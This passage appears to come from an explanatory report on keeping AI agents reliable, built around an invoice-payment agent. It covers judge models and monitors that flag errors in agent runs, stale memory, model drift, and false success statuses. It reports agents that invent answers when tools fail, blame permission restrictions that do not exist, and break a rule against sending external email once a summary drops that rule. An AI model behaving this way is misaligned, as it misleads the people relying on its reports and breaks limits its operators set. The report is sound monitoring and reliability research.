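| Finds two mistakes, three false alarms | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

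A checker could get half the points without reading the run if the score were the average, but it gets none that way with the product. Requiring all 30 labels to match would also prevent this, but then Scout would almost never score and would have little to learn from. The product has a milder version of this problem. If all four analyses miss every mistake, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which was best. The researchers added V so that an analysis could get some points for detecting that the run had gone wrong, even if it identified the wrong step.

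Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than frontier models many times its size, and that it could still locate mistakes in the biology runs, though its training included no biology. In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their runs, which raised its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Both results suggest that general-purpose models haven't fully learned to find mistakes, though a checker trained on code might still be poor at checking invoices.

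### Choosing an attempt or stopping a run

The researchers also used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Scout estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and they kept the one with the highest estimate.

| Who chooses | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
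| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is large in percentage points but amounts to only about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, already succeeded in 76.8% of single attempts. Scout's training data came mostly from terminal tasks, which may explain why it helped less with software.

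Choosing the best of several attempts is much easier for a checker than stopping a run that has gone wrong. The checker only has to rank a correct attempt above the others, and it can read each one to the end first. It doesn't need to find the mistake or decide whether an attempt is good enough. The invoice company could use this method if the agent prepared several batches in a test copy of the accounting system and the harness kept the best, but not for emails that the agent had already sent.

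A judge watching a live run can't see the later steps that might reveal a mistake. *Failure as a Process* (2026) gives an example in which an agent makes the decisive error at step 4, but nothing exposes it until a test at step 14. In *CatchBench* (2026), one method that had seen only the first quarter of each run scored 0.742 at telling failures from successes, which means it would rank a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 74% of the time. A simpler baseline scored 0.629. The better method is useful for deciding which runs to watch, but a poor basis for shutting one down.

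*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for agents that keep returning to the same few states. At a setting that produced no false alarms on a set of software runs, it caught only 11.3% of the failures. In another configuration it caught 95.5%, but most of the runs it monitored failed, and its alarms were right only 1.02 times as often as random alarms would have been.

### When most alarms are false

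Even a checker far better than those in TRAVERSE can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 3% of an agent's steps are wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, it would flag 270 of the 300 wrong steps and 485 of the 9,700 correct ones. Only 270 of its 755 alarms, or 36%, would be right.

In general, if a share q of steps is wrong, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

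qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most here:

| Change to the example | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| The judge detects every wrong step | 38% |
| False alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 74% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.3% | 90% |
| Only 0.3% of steps are wrong | 5% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, while better detection hardly helps. The last row shows that if the agent becomes more reliable and the judge stays the same, each alarm is less likely to be correct.

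In a 200-step invoice run, the judge would raise about 15 alarms every Monday, ten of them false. If the harness stopped the run at the first alarm, a flawless run would have about a 1 in 28,500 chance of finishing, assuming false alarms are independent. For 95% of flawless runs to finish, the judge could wrongly flag at most about one in 3,900 correct steps.

Judging the run once, as a whole, avoids this build-up, but most alarms can still be false. If one Monday run in ten went wrong and GPT-5.5 judged these runs as accurately as it judged the software runs in TRAVERSE, the accountant would get about 30 alarms a year, of which four would be right. She would probably stop reading them by spring. Naagarajan and Streif reach a similar conclusion about detectors of silent failures, and recommend using them to decide which runs a person should review first. This seems right for the invoices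 too, because a false alarm that moves a batch to the top of the accountant's pile wastes a few minutes of her time, whereas one that cancels the batch leaves 40 suppliers waiting.

### Newer judges

By September 2026, all six judges in TRAVERSE had newer successors or rivals. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the TRAVERSE instructions to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and o3. They checked the answers against an experiment instead of human labels. They took a failed software run, restored the computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue many times. In one run, the agent searched for the wrong part of the program at step 6. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it.

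The researchers did this for 47 failed runs by one agent, with an average of 331 continuations per run. The four judges gave 188 answers, and in only seven did they name the step where the agent's chance of success fell the most. At 66% of the steps they named, the chance didn't fall at all. Both GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, and in all 10 successful runs by a weaker agent.

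The judges may still have read the text correctly. The TRAVERSE instructions ask for a decision that changes the state of the task, while the biggest loss usually came at a step where the agent was only reading, such as opening a file and drawing the wrong conclusion. A judge that followed the instructions would often pass over such a step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell over several steps, with no single step responsible for most of the loss. Even the restart method picked the exact step only 28% of the time when the researchers simulated repeating it. Still, the researchers estimate that restarting at the measured point would raise success from 44% to 57%, while restarting where a judge pointed would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

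Most of GPT-6's alarms about successful runs were probably false, since a human annotator found a mistake in only one of the 10. Such an alarm can be correct, because agents sometimes recover from real mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, flagging none of the successful runs and 19 of 30 failed ones. The annotator flagged 23 of the failed runs, and the two gave the same answer for half of the 30. Opus 5.5 read the runs in a different format from the other judges, which may explain some of the difference. With only 10 successful runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

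The newest models can locate errors well when the text is short and they have a correct solution to compare it with. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was given a reference solution for each problem and identified the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 faulty maths solutions, while accepting 97 of 100 sound ones.

Scores fall again on harder material without an answer key. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight models 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. On average, the models located the first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions, and in 38% when they also had the correct final answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and only 4% of the sound ones. People find this difficult too. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed on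 the exact step only 43% of the time.

Judges also do better with a specific question. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks whether an agent's work meets each item on a list of criteria. Its F1 was 96% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and 91% with GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost less than 3% as much. The invoice company would therefore probably get more from asking "Does the amount in this draft equal the total on this invoice?" than from asking where the run went wrong. But a list of criteria covers only what its writer expected. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer tasks, the main judges identified harmful side effects less often than any other type of failure.

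### Can a model check its own work?

Agents rarely catch their own mistakes without outside evidence, so practitioners often conclude that a different system should do the checking. Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, told a conference panel, "You don't want AI to grade its own work" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*, Fortune). She compared separate checking to a newsroom, where one person writes and another edits.

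An automated checker can catch an agent's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Shen and colleagues' two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on 21. The GPT-6 judges were also consistent with themselves. When asked three times about the same run, GPT-6 Astra gave identical answers in 19 of 20 cases. This agreement doesn't confirm that the judges were right, because most of the steps that each judge named were ones where the agent had lost nothing. The results are fairly direct evidence that models from the same family share errors. They are weaker evidence about models from different companies, since all four judges came from OpenAI. They also don't show whether a model is too lenient towards its own work, because the agents were Qwen models.

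In the base-rate example, adding a second judge helps much more if the two judges' errors are independent. Suppose the harness raises an alarm only if both judges flag the same step, and each has 90% detection and 5% false alarms. With independent errors, the pair detects 81% of wrong steps and flags only 0.25% of correct ones, so 91% of its alarms are right. If the second judge repeats the first one's verdict nine times out of ten, only 38% of alarms are right, barely better than the 36% from one judge.

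The information a judge is given can matter as much as the choice of model. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that was given only the customer's goal and the agent's final reply. Its false alarm rate was 33%, even though it was instructed not to report a fault merely because it couldn't verify a step.

Extra information can also mislead a judge. Yeadon and colleagues gave judges physics solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told them it was known to be correct. On average, the judges flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had no reference answer. Fable 5, the best judge without a reference answer, went from flagging 83% to 19%. In many cases, a judge accepted a solution after previously naming its exact false step. A separate judge with a copy of the supplier list could fail in the same way. If the list contains the wrong account for Harlow Print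 and the judge is told it is correct, the judge will probably approve the payment.

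## What is verified context, and which errors does it prevent?

A wrong fact from an old note, a stranger's email or a guess can mislead the agent that prepares the payments. Verified context is meant to keep such unconfirmed facts out of the payments.

Four things need confirming about Harlow Print's bank account number. It has to come from the accounting system, not from the agent's notes. It has to belong to Harlow Print and not to Harlow Printing Supplies, a different supplier with a genuine account of its own. It has to be current on the day of the payment. It also has to reach the payment unaltered, without the model dropping a digit while copying it.

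W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, a 2024 draft of a web standard that W3C adopted in May 2025, describes similar checks for digital credentials, such as diplomas and licences. Before relying on a credential, the recipient checks who issued it, whom it concerns, and whether it is authentic and current. According to the draft, a credential's verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims" in it. Likewise, an account number the accountant entered wrongly could pass all four checks.

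### Paying a supplier that has changed banks

Suppose Harlow Print moved to a new bank last Wednesday. The accountant called the firm on the telephone number she already had, confirmed the change and entered the new account in the accounting system. On Monday, the agent could find the old account in its notes file, the new one in the supplier list, and one of the two printed on the invoice. A harness that uses verified context could handle the payment like this:

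1. The agent reads the tax number on the invoice, and the harness looks it up in the supplier list. It belongs to supplier 118, Harlow Print. A misread tax number would usually match no supplier, so the lookup would fail visibly.
2. The harness requests the record for supplier 118. The accounting system returns the new account number, the date of the change, the name of the person who made it and the version of the record, which is 7.
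3. The agent requests a payment draft and provides the supplier number, invoice number and amount. The harness copies the bank account from the record, so the model never has to type it.
4. The harness compares this account with the one printed on the invoice. If they differ, it holds the payment, because the list may be out of date or the invoice may be forged.
5. When the accountant releases the batch, the harness reads the record again. If it is still version 7, the payment goes out. If someone has changed it, the payment waits.

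The last step covers the time between preparing a payment and sending it, which could be a day or more. Similarly, in LEANGUARD, a guardrail designed by Sankar and colleagues, a user's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and one version of the data, and the agent can use it only once. If the accountant had approved a payment to the old account, the agent could not reuse her approval for the new one.

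### Why searching old notes is a poor substitute

Many agents look up facts in their own memory, often a collection of notes searched by similarity in meaning. This search works badly for facts that change. If one note gives Harlow Print's old account and another gives its new one, both match the question "Where does Harlow Print bank?" about equally well, so either could come first in the results.

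*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search returns outdated information, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. On the 468 facts reserved for the final test, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Choosing the more recent of the two best matches returned the current version 92.5% of the time.

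Sorting by date doesn't remove the old versions. In 97% of the searches, the top five results still contained both a current and an outdated version. Murshed then had two language models answer questions from the search results. One gave worse answers when the newer version was moved to the top than when the results stayed in their original order. In another comparison, two memory stores always returned the same statement first, but only one also returned older versions. When the notes showed no dates, the models answered correctly 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points more often with the store that left out older versions. The harness should therefore give the agent Harlow Print's current account and leave out the earlier ones.

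Deleting old versions requires recognizing that two notes describe the same fact. A method that looked for the exact name found the current version 97.2% of the time when every note used the full name, but only 16.9% of the time when later notes used short forms, such as a surname alone. Looser name matching, applied to both the question and the notes, reached 83.1%. In the agent's notes, "Harlow" could mean either firm, a problem an accounting system largely avoids by giving each supplier a number.

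### Agents with missing, outdated and corrected facts

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether remembered facts change what agents do. In a typical customer-service task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, they change the amount. In a session after that, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and a program checks whether the agent pays the latest one. Other tasks involved computer operations and personal assistance. The researchers confirmed that the agent could find the answer only in its memory.

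They ran these tests with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeated the customer-service part with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives success rates for facts that had changed. Its middle column shows the range across models and types of work.

| What the agent received | Three older models | Claude Sonnet 5, customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 0–5% | 0% |
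| Complete transcripts | 100% | 100% |
| Results of a similarity search | 30–95% | 75% |
| A summary rewritten after each session | 80–100% | 100% |
| A list of facts, with old values overwritten | 70–100% | 100% |

A stronger model cannot make up for a missing fact, and search results remained a weak point even for Sonnet 5. Success rates with search also varied unpredictably. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three repetitions of the same customer service test. Adding search to the list of facts gave worse results than the list alone, because the search reintroduced the outdated values.

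The researchers also planted false records in the customer-service memories of GPT-4.1 mini. Outdated records did the most harm. At the higher of two contamination rates, they lowered the combined system's success rate by 25 points, the only statistically significant drop. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

These results support using memory that replaces old values, but all the memory systems got their facts from conversations. None of the agents could check the agreed refund against an independent record. The experiment therefore shows how much harm outdated information can do, but it is only indirect evidence that agents should read the accounting system instead.

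### Invented arguments and empty answers

An agent can also search the right system for the wrong thing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory-data agent that was asked about defects at the station where workers bond parts. The agent searched for a station called "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was S4, so the search returned no rows. The agent took this to mean that there were no defects and reported excellent quality, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

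Chethan, who works for Siemens, solved this by letting the agent choose only from identifiers in the factory's own records. In a test with 72 tool calls and one model, Qwen3-32B, the share of invented identifiers fell from 43% to zero. This is expected, because the agent couldn't choose anything outside the list. It could still choose the wrong station, and five of the six simulated sites had only six stations. A list of suppliers would likewise stop the invoice agent from inventing a supplier number, but the agent could still choose the wrong Harlow firm because both would be on the list. Looking up the tax number first is safer because it leaves only one supplier.

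*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) attributes wrong tool arguments to incomplete requests, poor tool descriptions and irregular tool outputs, as well as to the model itself. If the payment tool has a field called "account", for example, the agent might enter the supplier's customer account instead of its bank account. The company could easily reduce this risk by renaming the field.

Sometimes the agent never consults the source. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. The harness caused much of this. In 462 of 469 wrong runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. A harness that waits for the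 tool's result before accepting an answer would prevent this.

Real tool calls can fail too. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately introduced faults into the tools of four agents, over 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, between 19% and 68% of runs ended correctly, and between 6% and 26% ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The agents typically accepted the faulty data without trying again or reporting a problem. A monitor that checked the tools' outputs and gave the agent instructions for proceeding raised the share of correct runs from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

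Missing data are particularly easy to misread. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents may invent a value or treat the gap as "none" or zero when a tool returns nothing usable. For example, if the accounting system fails to return the credit that Harlow Print owes the company, an agent that reads this as zero will pay the full €1,840. Other agents give no answer but blame a permission or policy restriction that doesn't exist, which would lead the accountant to investigate the wrong problem.

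The same paper compared instructions meant to prevent this and found that the effective ones named something the agent could do instead of answering. The invoice agent's instruction could be: "If the bank account or credit balance is missing, mark the invoice 'waiting for data', tell the accountant what is missing and continue with the next invoice." The accountant might not see the message until Tuesday, but the other 39 payments would not have to wait.

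### Notes with a source and an expiry date

Some useful facts don't fit in the accounting system, such as a trade name that Harlow Print uses on its invoices. The agent can keep these in its notes if each note points to its evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, recommends recording a note's source, date, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. It also recommends distinguishing what the agent observed from what it inferred. "The two Harlow firms are the same company" would then at least be labeled as an inference.

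GitHub (2026) uses notes of this kind in Copilot, its coding assistant. If Copilot learns that a version number must match in three files, it stores the rule with the exact lines that support it. Later agents are instructed to open those lines before applying the rule, and to save a corrected version if the code contradicts the note.

To test this, GitHub planted false notes that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents found the contradictions in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of Copilot's proposed changes when it had a memory and 83% when it didn't. The trial compared having a memory with having none, so it cannot show how much the checking contributed.

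The method suits facts about code because the code is the source of record and the agent can read it quickly. GitHub instead relies on Copilot's judgement of whether a user's personal preferences still apply. Copilot deletes any note that goes unused for 28 days, but checking and using a note can restart that period.

An expiry date limits how long an agent can use an outdated fact, but it doesn't detect when the fact changes. Suppose 40 suppliers each send one invoice a week and change banks once every five years on average, for a total of eight changes a year. If the agent reads the supplier list only every k weeks and uses its own copy in between, an average of (k − 1)/2 payments go to the old account after each change. If it reads the list every four weeks, that is 1.5 payments per change, or 12 a year. Reading the list on every run prevents these errors, provided the list is up to date,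 so an expiry date can't replace a fresh lookup for bank accounts.

### Evidence for a claim and the cause of an action

If a payment goes to the wrong account, the accountant will need one record of where the account number came from and another of why the agent used it. Wang and colleagues distinguish the evidence that supports a claim from the chain of events that led to an action, and point out that a false note can cause an action without supporting it.

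Suppose the log shows that the agent opened Harlow Print's record at step 61 and drafted the payment at step 65. The agent may still have copied the account number from its notes. Even if the number in the draft matches the record, that shows only that the record supports the number. To find out whether the notes influenced the agent, someone would have to repeat the step without them and see whether the result changes.

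Wang and colleagues also rank records by how they were produced. The harness can log directly which tools the agent called and what they returned. A person or a model has to judge afterwards whether that information supports a claim. The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, so a line in Monday's summary such as "I used the account from the supplier list" proves little. More detailed logging doesn't solve this. For an agent that someone will have to audit, the survey recommends keeping ordinary logs of each step and putting the remaining effort into making steps replayable and having people label them carefully.

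When the harness fills in the bank account number itself, the log records which version of the supplier record the number came from, which removes much of the uncertainty. The amount is harder to trace if the model read it from a scanned invoice. No logging system in the survey was reported to protect its records against later changes, so a company that expects a dispute with a supplier may need to arrange that protection separately.

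### Errors that remain when the facts are verified

The supplier list may be wrong. If a fraudster posing as Harlow Print persuades the accountant to enter a new account number, the harness will retrieve the false number every Monday. Reading the list more often won't catch the error, so the company has to check the change when someone makes it. The list changes only eight times a year, so the company could hold the first payment after each change until a second employee has called the supplier.

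Agents can also fail to use a correct fact they have been given. Mishra and Mishra found 55 cases in which the search results given to GPT-4.1 mini contained the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The agent may have used the latest value somewhat more often than that, because the counting program missed some values that the agent had used in a different format. Often the old value appeared beside the new one, with no date to show which was current. The agent then chose the old one, asked the user or took an average.

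A request that takes an outdated fact for granted makes this much worse. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly makes an older fact obsolete. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked about each scenario in three ways. The table shows how often two models and CUPMEM, the researchers' own memory system, handled scenarios like this one correctly.

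| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 69% | 9% | 89% |
| Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 14% | 2% | 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 55% | 17% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested, though newer ones may do better. It usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but mostly accepted the fact when a request assumed it was true. CUPMEM compares new information with older notes as it arrives and marks the notes that no longer hold. Its results were achieved with GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model that scored below 10% on each of the three questions by itself. Even with CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini used the new information in fewer than half of the ordinary requests.

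A rerun task repeats its assumptions every time. If the accountant's saved instruction includes "Pay Harlow Print into its usual account at Northbank", it will contradict the supplier list every Monday after Harlow Print changes banks. She should leave such facts out of the instruction and tell the agent where to look them up.

Having all the facts doesn't guarantee a good decision either. On customer-service tasks that required several remembered facts at once, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded only 60% of the time, even with complete transcripts of the earlier sessions. Similarly, an invoice agent could have the right supplier, account and amount, plus a delivery note showing that only half the order arrived, and still pay the full invoice.

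It's sometimes unclear whether an agent's decision was bad. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 complete transcripts, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for the three older models. It quoted the correct refund but asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying it, because the amount "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". This counted as a failure, but the researchers consider it arguably the right behaviour for a real company, since a dishonest customer could have talked the agent into a larger refund. The test was small and covered one type of work, and Claude Sonnet 5 paid the refunds without objecting. A record of who had approved the amount would probably have settled whether to pay.

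### The cost in privacy

Verified context can require giving an agent access to more personal data, for example if one of the company's suppliers is self-employed and uses their home as a business address. Wang and colleagues warn that detailed records of an agent's work increase the exposure of private information, and that private details in an agent's memory can influence later actions. Storing the evidence for a note can add to this exposure. For example, GitHub's notes on personal preferences may include direct quotations from the user. Users can view and delete these notes, and Copilot uses them only in that user's own sessions.

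Letting the harness fill in the bank account helps with privacy as well as accuracy. The model needs only the supplier number, so the account number doesn't have to appear in its input or in the transcript that the company keeps. The log can also refer to version 7 of the record without copying its contents, but the accounting system has to keep old versions so that someone can later check which account the agent used. The company must then decide how long to keep a former supplier's bank details.

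## Why can a task that worked last month fail without warning?

A fresh lookup keeps the invoice agent from paying into an old bank account. But the lookup needs a working connection, permission to read the supplier list, and records in a format the agent can interpret. Any of these can change while the accountant's instruction stays the same.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent built in the legal department of a large aerospace company by staff with no training in reliability engineering. The agent had begun to handle sensitive work when someone asked how the company would notice if it stopped working correctly, and who would receive the alert. Nobody could answer. Such an agent depends on services that other people keep changing, although to its makers it looks like a spreadsheet that stays as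 they left it.

### What can change around the instruction

Levy and Berger sort the possible failures into nine classes and give a check for each. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice run.

| Failure class | What to check | Example in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model is available, its settings still work, and results hold up when it changes | A new model interprets "the past week" as Monday to Friday |
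| Tool | A short test call returns the expected fields and handles errors | The supplier search starts returning only the first 20 matches |
| Retrieval | The agent can reach its sources, and test queries find the expected material | Invoices now arrive in a different mailbox folder |
| Permission | Logins, access tokens and connections are still active | The mailbox login expires |
| Output | The result is complete and has the required fields, format and language | Drafts lack invoice numbers |
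| Scheduling | Runs start on time and in order, the last one succeeded, and notifications arrive | The Monday run never starts |
| Semantic degradation | Sample tasks still produce results with the expected properties | More costs go to the wrong department |
| Ownership | The agent has a current owner and a contact for problems | The accountant leaves |
| Governance | The company has a record of the agent's importance, versions and retirement date | Two agents process the same mailbox |

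Several of these changes produce no error message. If invoices start arriving in a different folder, the agent can still open the old one, find it empty and report that there are no new invoices.

An expired permission is easier to notice, but only if someone is waiting for the result. When the GitHub connection behind a Claude Code cloud task has expired, Anthropic skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns the task off until the user reconnects and restarts it. The accountant would notice on Monday that she had no payments to approve. But if she had another agent that wrote to her only when it found a duplicate payment, she couldn't tell from the lack of messages whether it had found none or had stopped running in March.

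Permissions can also last too long. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a stored login can keep granting access long after the user meant it to end. Similarly, an agent may repeat a procedure that worked before, even though it no longer fits the situation. The survey recommends asking of everything an agent stores what authorizes its use and whether anyone can undo its effects. The 435 works it classifies focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or correcting it, though the survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field.

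Who owns a task depends partly on the product. A Claude Code cloud task belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with teammates. If the accountant left, her successor wouldn't find the task in his account, and whoever closed hers might not know that the supplier payments depended on it. Warp has a command that lists all of a team's scheduled agents, which makes it less likely that a task will be overlooked in this way.

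### Checking whether an agent is still ready

Levy and Berger propose "continuous assurance", a recurring process that tests whether an agent still has what it needs. The person who builds an agent registers its owner, its purpose, everything it depends on and a few examples of good results. The company turns these into a readiness contract, a list of conditions that must hold before anyone relies on the agent. Checks run on a schedule and after known changes. Failures are reported to the owner or, for important work, to an administrator, and the company may restrict the agent's use until someone fixes the problem.

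For the invoice run, a program could open the mailbox and the supplier list at 7:45 every Monday, confirm that a search for Harlow Print returns supplier 118, and create and delete a test draft. These checks wouldn't show whether the payments were right. Levy and Berger aim only to detect operational failures early, because some go unnoticed until the "recoverability window" has closed and nobody can undo the harm.

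They don't say how long this window is, and it must vary with the task. The accountant can delete a wrong payment draft at any time before she releases it, but she may never recover a transfer that the recipient has already spent. The interval between checks can't be longer than the window. Suppose the company can reverse a mistake for ten days, and mistakes begin at random times. Even a perfect check every 30 days would come in time for only one mistake in three, while a weekly check would always come in time.

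The evidence for the proposal is thin. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom version of ChatGPT and gave it six scenarios, such as a missing source document and an agent with no owner. Its findings matched the expected ones in all six, and where it lacked evidence it reported the agent's readiness as unknown. But they wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings, and they didn't measure how many failures the auditor would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. None of the scenarios involved a changed model, an expired permission, a broken schedule or gradually worsening answers. The auditor also runs on a model that can change, and nothing automatically checks the auditor.

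### When the model changes under the same name

*Silent Updates* (2026) cites studies in which commercial models changed, often without notice to users. A company may therefore receive a different version from the one it tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can redirect to updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

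Some model names include a date and normally refer to one fixed version, but even these may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator in eight runs in May 2026 and repeated them in June. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers had confirmed that the procedure and the model's address were the same, and the paper concludes that only a silent update can plausibly explain the change. But this is only one case, and eight results of exactly zero could also mean that something in the measurement had broken.

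Deliberately switching models can cause problems too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on the same programming prompts. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required structured data varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, another wrapped its output in extra data, and some added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. An extra sentence that a person could ignore can make a payment record unreadable to a program. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in the service, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure just as well. They made the comparison by hand, on a small scale.

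*RADE* (2026) proposes a way to find such changes before they affect real work. The operator keeps a fixed set of test requests, gives them to the old and new versions, and measures how often the outcome differs:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the kind of outcome that version t produces, such as answering, asking a person or authorizing an action. The invoice company could check for changes using old invoices whose correct results it knows. As with trial runs, it would need about 150 invoices for a 95% chance of catching a change that affects 2% of cases.

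Some outcomes will differ even if the model is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2023 tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, even though the version had not changed. At a rate of 5%, 150 invoices would produce seven or eight differences by chance, which could easily hide the three caused by a real change. The company should therefore run the old version twice to find out how much variation is normal.

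The formula also counts only the kind of outcome. If the old model drafts a payment of €1,840 and the new one drafts €1,480, both have drafted a payment, so D doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends checking the answers for correctness as well.

### Why a run that did nothing can count as a success

A scheduler records how a session ended, and an agent can end its session normally without doing its task. Claude Code labels past runs as succeeded, failed or cancelled, but Anthropic warns that these labels describe how the session ended, "not whether Claude completed the work your prompt describes". Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript. If the invoice agent lost its connection to the mailbox, it could write that it could not read any invoices, and the run would still count as a success.

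Warp gives a similar warning to users who tell an agent to test its own changes, because a completed run doesn't mean the tests passed.

A false success can also start other work. ConnectOnion's *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work* (2026) describes four agent jobs that ran in sequence overnight. The first used up its allowed steps and printed "Task incomplete". But the program returned exit code 0, which conventionally means success, so the system marked the job successful and started the other three. This is an anecdote from a company that makes software for building agents, but the same thing would happen with any scheduler that checks only the exit code.

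Other runs never start or never finish. Tasks under Claude Code's /loop command stop when the user closes the session, and Anthropic doesn't run the missed ones later. Cloud runs don't start once the account has reached its usage limit, unless the user has turned on extra paid usage. If the harness repeatedly blocks an agent's actions, the run pauses until a person answers, which may take all weekend.

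The company can guard against all of these by checking for the result the task should have produced. At 9:00 every Monday, a separate program could count the new payment drafts in the accounting system and alert the accountant if any seem to be missing. The program needs its own schedule, because a check at the end of the agent's run won't happen if the run never starts.

It also needs an expected number of drafts. Comparing the drafts with the invoice emails would reveal even one missing draft, but if the invoices had moved to another folder, the program would find no emails and no drafts, and the counts would match. A minimum number of drafts per week would catch this. If the company receives an average of 40 invoices a week and they arrive independently, fewer than 25 would arrive by chance only about once in four years. An alarm for fewer than 25 drafts would detect an empty folder or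 a run that stopped halfway, though not two missing invoices.

If an agent usually has nothing to report, the company could require it to send a message after every run saying how many payments it examined. The company could also occasionally plant a harmless duplicate to see whether the agent finds it.

### How a summary can erase an instruction

An agent can also lose part of its instructions during a run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary is usually meant to keep what the agent needs to continue working, so it may omit a rule from the start of the run that doesn't seem important for that.

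Shiyang Chen measured the effect with seven models in *Governance Decay* (2026). Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work. The harness then compacted the history, and the agent received a request to do what the rule prohibited. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule.

No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, which summarized the history, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations occurred only when the summary omitted the rule. Agents broke it in 38% of those 315 sessions and in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it. These counts include sessions in which Chen tried to make the summary omit the rule. A language model judged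 whether each rule had survived.

The length of the history was not the cause. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in a full history of 5,900 tokens but broke it 60% of the time when it received a summary without the rule. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero. In another test, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it:

| Who wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
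|---|---|---|---|
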